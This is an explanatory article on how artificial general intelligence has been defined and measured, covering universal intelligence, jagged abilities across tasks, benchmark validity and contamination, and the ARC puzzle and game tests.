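# Defining and measuring general intelligence in AI systems with uneven abilities

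## What is being measured, and why uneven ability is a problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability. Beyond that, researchers and companies disagree about which abilities count, how high "human-level" is, and whether a system must match people at everything or only on balance. These differences mattered little while no program came near any version of the goal. Today the best AI systems outscore specialists on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, yet still misread simple pictures that most people understand at a glance. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its new model GPT-6 Astra. The journalist George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that machines met some older definitions of AGI several years ago and still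 fall short of others.

### Where the term comes from

The researcher Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technology might set off an arms race. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His test was whether a system could replace a person in tasks such as managing a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The system need not be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to its work.

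The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and wanted a better title than "Real AI", their provisional one. Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* recounts that he emailed people for ideas and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives the date as 2001 and says he did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book was published as *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007). In the passage that Burnell and colleagues quote from it, AGI means systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" and self-control, can solve varied problems, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built.

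A system can fit one of these definitions much better than the other. One that could do every job in a factory because its builders had trained it on each job separately would go a long way toward meeting Gubrud's definition, but it would fail the book's definition as soon as the factory needed something new.

### Three possible targets

A measure of intelligence can cover what a system does, the abilities that supposedly underlie its behavior, or how readily it learns.

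Gubrud's definition concerns *capability*, meaning what a system can do when tested, regardless of what happens inside it. Anyone measuring capability has to report both how well the system performs and its *task breadth*, the number of kinds of task it can do to a stated standard. A system can easily have one without the other. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tests for breadth with 615 questions from 238 business cases in eighteen disciplines. The top models score above 87 percent with partial credit, and fewer than 7 percent of the questions are too hard for every leading model. Any single model may fail a much larger share, because the second figure counts only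 the questions that all of them fail.

Psychologists usually want test scores to measure a *cognitive construct*, an ability such as working memory or reasoning that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from many test results. Constructs are useful because if a system really does reason well, researchers should be able to predict how it will do on tasks that nobody has tried yet. Psychologists have drawn up inventories of these abilities in people, such as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and AI researchers have borrowed from them. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their own inventory, which defines each ability by what a system accomplishes and leaves the mechanism open. Saying that a language model has memory in this sense implies nothing about whether it stores things as a brain does.

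Goertzel and Pennachin's definition leans toward *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. By this measure, a high score counts for less if it took an enormous amount of practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. A reasonable reply draws on a point in Gubrud's paper, that people can copy a finished machine without putting each copy through twenty years of education. Someone who only wants the work done therefore has little reason to care how much reading went into the first copy, but the amount matters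 more to someone who wants to know how the machine will cope with unfamiliar work.

The same result can be strong evidence about one of the three targets and weak evidence about the others. If a system gets 95 percent on a mathematics exam, it can evidently solve problems like those on the exam. The score doesn't establish that it reasons well, because it may have seen near-copies of the problems in training. Judging how efficiently it learns also requires knowing how much mathematics it had already seen.

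### Benchmarks, baselines and validity

People usually compare AI systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Relating a score to human ability also requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, experts in the relevant fields scored 65 percent and the best model at the time scored 39 percent. Models outscored the experts within about a year.

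Comparisons between AI systems and people depend heavily on who the people are and what they may use. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which a system built from language models correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The cases were unusually hard, and the physicians were generalists. The experimenters also barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues, both of which are normal in medical practice. Specialists with access to a library would probably have narrowed the gap, but the study doesn't show by how much.

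A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability that people say it measures. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, shows how a test can fall short. Finding a fault should require reading the code, but models could often name the faulty file from the written complaint alone, and did so far more often for projects in the benchmark than for projects outside it. They had probably memorised the benchmark's projects during training, which would mean that some of the score reflects recall. Margondai and colleagues cite a large review that found weaknesses in construct validity in nearly all the benchmarks it covered, either in how their makers defined what they wanted to measure or in how well the tasks represented it.

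David Rein, of the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) that a model's success in exams designed for people, such as the bar exam or the medical boards, gives few guarantees of expert-level work in messy, real conditions. The inference is safer for a human candidate. Someone who can pass the bar exam can usually also follow a client's story and notice when a document is missing, so the exam does not have to test those skills.

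### One quantity in people, perhaps not in machines

That tendency is part of a broader pattern. When a large group of people takes a varied set of mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do better than average on the rest. Vocabulary correlates with arithmetic, arithmetic with puzzles about shapes, and negative correlations are rare. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904 and summarised it by a *general factor*, or "g factor", a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many different tests. IQ tests are designed to estimate where a person stands on it. Because of these correlations, it makes some sense to call one person more intelligent than another without naming a task, and Goertzel lists the echo of "g factor" among the merits of the name AGI. The factor summarises how people differ, but it does not prove that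 brains contain a single thing called intelligence, and psychologists still argue about what produces the correlations.

Human abilities tend to be correlated, but nothing guarantees this in machines. People share a basic brain structure, grow up over many years, and mostly go to school, so whatever helps or harms one ability tends to affect others. Engineers, by contrast, can build a program that only plays chess. Language models are a less clear case. All their abilities come from the same training, so a general factor might well appear across them, but researchers have to test for it because it doesn't follow from the human data. Without a general factor, a high score on one test is weak evidence about performance on another.

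### Jagged abilities

*Jaggedness* is unevenness in a system's abilities across tasks, judged against the human pattern. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for it. Because nobody is equally good at everything, the paper counts a system as smooth when its strengths and weaknesses fall on the same tasks as people's.

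In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that AI systems could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. Much of this is still true. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The models were unreliable mainly in basic visual perception, where extra time to reason helped little. They could solve nearly every prompt if they had several tries, but not consistently across repeated attempts and slight changes to the question.

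The word "jagged" entered the discussion with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, first released in 2023 and published in final form in 2026. It reports a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task unaided to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it.

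About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that included brainstorming, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the steps, worked about 25 percent faster, and earned marks 32 percent higher on average from human graders. The 2023 working paper gave a figure of 40 percent, which reviews such as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) repeat.

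The remaining consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the accompanying interviews showed that the answer it suggested was wrong. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5 percent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and only 60 percent of those with both GPT-4 and the instruction in prompting. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the worse results to consultants relying too heavily on GPT-4, which processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews. Graders who did not know the right answer found the recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

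The researchers deliberately adjusted the brand case through several rounds of pretesting until GPT-4 could not solve it without human guidance, so the experiment cannot show how often such cases turn up in ordinary work. It does show that experts may have no warning of them, even in work they know well. The experiment also measured people using GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 itself, so a consultant who ignored the model would presumably have done as well as the group without it.

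Later research has found similar losses elsewhere, and has also found that the tasks where they occur change over time. Margondai and colleagues report that simply pairing a person with an AI often gives worse results than the better of the two would achieve alone. The largest body of evidence for this is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of which predate current models. Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that a new model may bring any task within reach. The business-case results suggest that this has happened for many tasks, since scores on those questions rose by about 23 percentage points in two years within one family of models. But those scores are for models working alone, so they don't show whether people have become any better at knowing when to trust the answers.

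*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds of unevenness, including benchmarks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones and cases where more reasoning lowers accuracy. Jaggedness probably comes partly from how developers train models. The AI developer Andrej Karpathy, whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, observes that abilities "spike" near subjects where a computer can verify the answers, since training can then reward correct ones automatically. How much trouble jaggedness causes in practice depends on whether users can predict where a model will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes this its central point, arguing that a change of phrasing or formatting may flip a result, so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use.

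### Two systems, four tests

Suppose two systems take the same four tests, each scored out of 100. System A scores 90, 90, 90 and 10. System B scores 70 on all four.

| Rule | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| Lowest score | 10 | 70 | B |
| Number of tests above 80 | 3 | 0 | A |

Two people could agree on every one of these scores and still disagree about which system is more intelligent, because they disagree about *compensability*, or how far a strength in one area should be allowed to make up for a weakness in another. The mean allows full compensation, point for point. The lowest score, here called the system's *capability floor*, allows none. Counting tests above 80 ignores how far a score falls below 80: A would still have three whether it scored 79 or zero on the last test. An intermediate rule is the geometric mean, the fourth root of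 the product of the four scores. It gives A about 52 and B 70, because one very low number reduces a product more than it reduces a sum. Every measure of general intelligence needs some such rule, whether or not its designers defend their choice.

The choice of a sensible rule depends partly on what the system is for. An employer who can hand over three jobs and keep the fourth should prefer A, while one who must leave the system alone with whatever comes in should prefer B. The first employer gains from A only if they know which job to keep, and the consultants with the brand case didn't know that.

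The list of tests matters as much as the rule. If the designers split the fourth ability into two tests and A scores 10 on both, its mean falls to 58. If they instead split one of A's strong abilities and A scores 90 on both tests, its mean rises to 74. B stays at 70 either way. The number of tests for each ability therefore acts as that ability's weight, even if nobody intended it.

The raw scores alone also don't show which of the two systems is jagged. Suppose the fourth test is multiplying ten-digit numbers without pencil and paper, and people also average 90, 90, 90 and 10. Then A has the human profile, and B, with four identical scores, is jagged relative to people.

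## Universal intelligence: an average over all environments

One way to avoid arguing over which tests to include is to include every possible test. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a measure that does this. Shane Legg had earlier suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of ideal learning machines. They reviewed dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, then defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they thought captured what those definitions had in common. Most of the paper is about turning this definition into an equation.

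Legg and Hutter set out to measure capability, so they would count a machine as intelligent even if it did well everywhere by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table. Learning still affects the score, because the agent enters each environment without knowing the rules and usually misses reward until it works them out.

### The formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them, such as a chess game, a maze or a job. They take turns: the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Rewards replace instructions because many agents, including dogs and simple programs, can't follow an explanation of the task. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With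 fair coins it should always guess one head, which comes up half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
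- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, averaged over any chance events.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits (zeros and ones) of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the weighted rewards for every environment in E.

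Kolmogorov complexity is low for anything with a strong pattern. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because the shortest program that can print them is about as long as the list itself.

Legg and Hutter couldn't give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight to favor agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In IQ tests, similarly, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more elaborate formula that fits the same four numbers gives 58. An environment that is complex in this sense isn't necessarily difficult, because it may have a very intricate structure and still give full reward whatever the agent does.

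### A worked example

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and the other with a complexity of 10.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (3 bits) | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Complex (10 bits) | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.101 |

B has a much higher unweighted average than A, 0.9 against 0.5, yet A has the higher universal intelligence because the simple environment has 128 times the weight of the complex one. B's small shortfall in the simple environment lowers its score by 0.025, while A's complete failure in the complex one lowers its score by less than 0.001. The formula sets no minimum capability, so strengths can make up for weaknesses without limit, and the complexity of each environment determines how much they count. A jagged agent can therefore outscore a reliable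 all-rounder as long as its failures are in complex environments.

All-rounders do better in the full sum than this example suggests, because complex environments far outnumber simple ones. One three-bit environment has the same weight as 128 ten-bit environments, but an agent that failed in nearly all the complex ones would still lose a good deal of its score. Narrow systems do badly for a related reason. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would collect a high reward for chess and very little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

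Legg and Hutter were less sure where to place people. Much of the human brain deals with information from human senses, so they suggested that people might not score far above some learning algorithms. The measure counts an agent's failures only by how much weighted reward the agent loses. It doesn't compare the agent's abilities with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so it can't measure jaggedness as such.

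### Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because there is no general method for finding the Kolmogorov complexity of even a single environment. Proving that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no procedure can always distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter accepted this and compared their definition with the mathematical definition of randomness, which is precise even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

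*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) tries to turn the idea into a test that an examiner could give to a person, an animal or a program. It is called an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adapts to the examinee's level to avoid wasting time on environments that are far too easy or far too hard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure. They also required environments to react immediately, so that a short session would be informative, and to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random would gain nothing on average.

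Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had. In the worked example, A's lead would disappear if the weight of the complex environment rose from about 0.001 to 0.025. The adaptive design saves time by treating success in complex environments as a sign that the examinee could handle simpler ones. That is usually a safe assumption for people, but a jagged AI system might fail in simple environments that the test would seldom include.

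Legg and Veness (2011) approximated the measure more directly in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands, and treated each program as an environment. Random generation applies the weighting automatically, because the chance of producing a particular program by tossing a coin for each bit halves with every bit added. They discarded programs that ran for too long and ran the rest twice, with the rewards reversed the second time, so that a random agent would score zero.

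The researchers tested most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs, and the ranking matched their expectations. The random agent came last, simple learning algorithms came next, and an approximation of Hutter's ideal agent came first. The approximation learned slowly, so it needed long trials to reach first place. Programs of 20 symbols or more made up a significant share of the sample, so complex environments counted for more than the worked example might suggest.

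Legg and Veness also describe a different test by another group, in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. They suspected that its small, randomly generated worlds suited algorithms better than people. If they were right, a test can be free of human content and still favor one kind of examinee. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) still lists the anytime test among proposed tests, but notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

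### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The theory uses the language of a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program, but there is no standard reference machine. Legg and Veness point out that a language built around lists would need only short programs to describe environments full of lists, and so would give those environments more weight. A language built around logical rules would favor logic puzzles.

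The choice of machine matters in Legg and Hutter's formula because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A program for one machine will run on another if a translator program comes first, so switching machines changes any complexity by at most the length of a translator. For many purposes that change is negligible, since a few extra bits mean little in a program of a million bits. But if a second machine needed 10 bits for the first environment in the worked example and 3 bits for the second, B would win by 0.126 to 0.001.

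In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how extreme the effect can be for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, using a weighted average over every possible environment. No computer can run AIXI, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence when it and the measure use the same reference machine.

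In the proof, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that never rewards an agent that makes the same first move as AIXI, and gives full reward forever to any agent that makes a different one. They then give this environment, say, 99 percent of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.01 and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.99. The theory allows these weights because every other environment still has some weight. A related construction shows that, with other weights, any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter, the second of whom helped invent the measure, conclude that it is "entirely subjective".

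The result badly weakens Legg and Hutter's original claim that the measure involves no subjective criteria. They had conceded that changing the reference machine could reorder the agents. Two examiners who agree on a machine must agree on every score, but the mathematics does not determine which machine they should choose. Hibbard (2011) had already shown, in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, that the measure can be unbiased only if the choice of machine is restricted.

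Defenders reply that the damaging machines are contrived, and that nobody would design a language with an especially short command for trapping AIXI. Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness also found that their rankings held after several small changes to BF, although they admitted that a single language was only "one data point". They added that a very powerful agent would do well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments first. They didn't expect the same of more limited agents, which are the only kind anyone can test.

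A full defense would need a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for machines that others can imitate with short programs, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translator to or from some ordinary machine, but Leike and Hutter note that someone then has to choose the ordinary machine. Such a rule also might not exclude much. One of their contrived machines makes AIXI stick to a set routine as long as the routine's expected reward is more than 1 percent of the maximum, and it can run the original machine's programs with only seven extra bits.

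The defenders' reply handles the most extreme cases, since an examiner acting in good faith wouldn't pick a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores very high. But it doesn't resolve ordinary cases, in which two sensible languages rank two fairly good agents differently.

Other critics object to favoring simple environments at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Veness mention the alternative of a reference machine that closely resembles the real world, which would weight each challenge by how likely an agent is to meet it. They used BF because such a machine would be far harder to build.

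### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that giving every problem the same weight would make a measure useless, though it might seem fairer. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version from the 1990s about programs that learn to sort things into two classes. The learner sees some examples with the right answers and must then classify examples it hasn't seen. When all possible problems of this kind count equally, every learner gets an average of exactly 50 percent of the unseen examples right.

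To see why, suppose two examples remain and the answer to each is yes or no. The possible pairs of answers are yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. A learner that guesses yes-yes gets two, one, one and none right, for an average of one. A learner that guesses yes-no gets one, two, none and one right, and also averages one. The earlier examples don't help, because each of the four pairs follows them equally often in the set of all possible problems.

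Any measure that ranks one system above another must therefore give some tasks more weight than others. Some critics have used the theorems to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it weights environments unequally. They are right, but this also makes the ranking depend on the weights. Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of the measure that uses simpler machines with a finite number of states.

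Goldblum and colleagues found that the problems people care about look nothing like an even sample of all possible problems. Nearly all possible data sets have no pattern. At most about one string of bits in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than itself. Real data sets, however, compress well, so they contain patterns a learner can find. To test how widely one kind of learner could be applied, the researchers rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, into images and trained neural networks designed for vision on them. The networks learned successfully even though the tables had no spatial structure.

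This is good evidence that a single learner that favors simple patterns can handle a wide range of real problems, and it makes Legg and Hutter's preference for simplicity look less arbitrary. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) similarly argues that one universal bias can succeed in all "interesting" problem domains. But someone still has to decide what counts as interesting, and the evidence of shared structure doesn't determine which reference machine to use.

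### Is any intelligence general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". According to Fast Company (2025), he argued that people are good at some physical tasks and at dealing with one another, but that computers are better at chess, calculators at arithmetic, and other animals at other things. In his view, people think of themselves as general only because they can't even imagine many of the problems they can't solve.

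The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers brains "extremely general" because, given enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can compute.

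LeCun is right that humans are specialized if "general" means good at all possible problems, counted equally. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out that kind of generality for people and machines alike, so they can't support his contrast between specialized humans and anything else. A human expert, a chess program and a tossed coin would all have the same average score over every possible classification problem, counted equally. Hassabis can reasonably set that average aside, because almost all the problems in it have no pattern and nobody wants them solved.

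The examples of chess and arithmetic show that human performance is far from the highest possible, but they are weaker evidence about the breadth of tasks humans can do. Someone who can play passable chess, cook a meal and settle an argument between neighbors has broad abilities, even if a specialist would do better at each.

One weakness of Hassabis's argument about computation is that any laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run every program, and that wouldn't make it intelligent. The phrase "enough data" is also a problem, because a learner that has seen every case has nothing left to predict. His better argument, which Webull reported, is that people evolved to hunt and gather yet invented chess, science and modern engineering. This is evidence that human ability extends far beyond the tasks that shaped the brain.

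It doesn't fully answer LeCun's point about imagination, because people thought of all those achievements themselves. A fairer test would use problems that no person chose. The small random worlds that Legg and Veness mention come close to this, and people did no better in them than a simple algorithm. That supports LeCun only modestly, because it is one result and the worlds may have suited the algorithm.

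LeCun called the disagreement largely semantic and objected to treating "general" as a synonym for "human-level", but he does use the second term. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that he said training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, while Hassabis expected human-level AGI in five to ten years. Both men evidently think that a machine could fall short of people overall, a comparison that only makes sense if human tasks are given most of the weight.

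LeCun developed his position with three colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The paper rejects Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible", because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. This is a fair objection to universal intelligence as an engineering goal, but a weaker objection to the measure, which can rank agents even if none of them can reach the maximum score.

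Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy will do better by using it on a few tasks than by dividing it among infinitely many, since each task's share would shrink toward zero. This argument is conclusive only if every task must be learned separately. Tasks often share structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several together can then improve performance. They also describe cases where tasks compete for space in the same network and performance on all of them suffers. Their best example of specialization is AlphaFold, a system built to predict protein shapes, which set a new standard of accuracy.

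The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks they can't. Progress would be measured by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which is close to how the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence. But one system might learn to predict protein structures in a day and take a year to learn to fold laundry, while another did the reverse. Ranking them by speed would still require weighting the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", a term they deliberately leave for others to define. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards.

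## The ARC tests: how efficiently a system learns

In 2019 Chollet, who was then at Google, argued for measuring how well AI systems learn. Researchers had long compared systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as chess or Go. Chollet objected that developers can raise a system's score on almost any task without necessarily making it better at learning something else. They can build in prior knowledge, as when programmers write their understanding of chess into the program. They can also train the system on nearly every situation it will meet, so that it doesn't have to adapt to anything.

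People allow for prior experience when they judge one another's ability to learn. If two students get 90 percent on a Spanish exam, one after growing up in Madrid and the other after three months of lessons, the second is probably the better language learner.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Four terms pin this down:

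- *Scope* is the set of tasks on which someone is judging the system.
- *Priors* are whatever the system already has that helps with a task before it starts learning it, whether a programmer built it in or earlier training left it there.
- *Experience* is the useful information the system takes in while it learns the task.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how much the test demands beyond what the practice material teaches. It is zero if a system can pass by repeating what worked in practice.

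Leaving out some detail, the formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet measures the last three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity. Each is roughly a share of the shortest program that solves the task, so a system with priors of 0.1 starts with a tenth of the solution. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.8. Both have priors of 0.1, but the first needs 0.1 of experience and the second needs 0.7. The first scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 4, and the second scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 1.

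The formula shares two problems with universal intelligence. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the formula can guide the design of a test but can't give a real system a score. Someone also has to choose the scope and decide how much each task counts. Chollet makes that choice openly. He wants to compare machines with people on the kinds of task people can do, so he doesn't need a neutral set of environments. The formula still averages across tasks, so quick learning on some can make up for slow learning on others.

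*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. The other doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. This weaker claim seems right. Someone who learned a great deal when young but now learns slowly may still solve very hard problems, and it would be odd to call that person unintelligent.

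### The grid puzzles and how they fell

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper by the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explains how their design follows the definition. The puzzles rely only on *core knowledge*, psychologists' term for basic notions such as simple geometry and the fact that objects persist, so priors should be similar for everyone. Each puzzle comes with only a handful of examples, which keeps experience low. Each is also unique, so memorizing old puzzles shouldn't help.

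ARC-AGI-1 remained largely unsolved for about five years. In the first public contest, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely raised scores. A contest entry in 2024 reached 53.5 percent through *test-time training*, adjusting a model on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, then showed that general-purpose models could solve such puzzles too.

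The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the puzzles take several steps of reasoning, and people spend about 300 seconds on each instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest score that year was 24 percent, at 20 cents per puzzle. A year later four teams passed 85 percent, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

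Another 2026 entry, which Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. The entry uses several AI agents that separately write and test small programs that might carry out the transformation. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the score to the combination of many design choices.

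Some of this progress comes from better reasoning, but the Foundation believes that some also comes from *contamination*, the presence of test material, or something very like it, in a system's training data. Although the private puzzles stayed private, a developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this until it has practiced on millions. A supposedly new puzzle will then closely resemble some that the model has already solved, so it hardly has to adapt.

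The Foundation's evidence comes from its own test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt did not name the test or mention the colors that the digits represent on screen. Yet in its reasoning the model correctly matched 3 to green ("Target is Green (3)") and 6 to magenta. The model is very unlikely to have guessed this color code, so it was almost certainly trained on ARC data.

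That doesn't establish that Google trained it on millions of imitations, because the public puzzles had been online since 2019 and a model trained on the web could have learned the colors from them. The Foundation leaves open whether the exposure was intentional. Intent doesn't matter for Chollet's purposes, because either way the system started with more relevant knowledge than the test assumes.

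### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt for AI systems is a few lines long and begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In one game, the player has to discover that the grid is something like a maze with guards and moving patrols.

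The games test four abilities:

- *Exploration* is getting information by acting, since the game doesn't volunteer any.
- *Modeling* is turning what the player has seen into an account of how the game works that predicts what will happen next.
- *Goal-setting* is working out which situations are worth aiming for.
- *Planning and execution* is finding a route to the goal and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

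Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid anything resembling an existing video game. To keep the games different from one another, they treated two games as too similar if they found a single program that solved both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

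The games were divided partly to limit contamination. The 25 public games are easy and serve as a demonstration. The other 110 are private and harder, and they deliberately work differently so that practice on the public games won't help much. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the other half are for the annual contest.

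The Foundation screened candidate games on members of the public at a testing center in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 games. About ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level.

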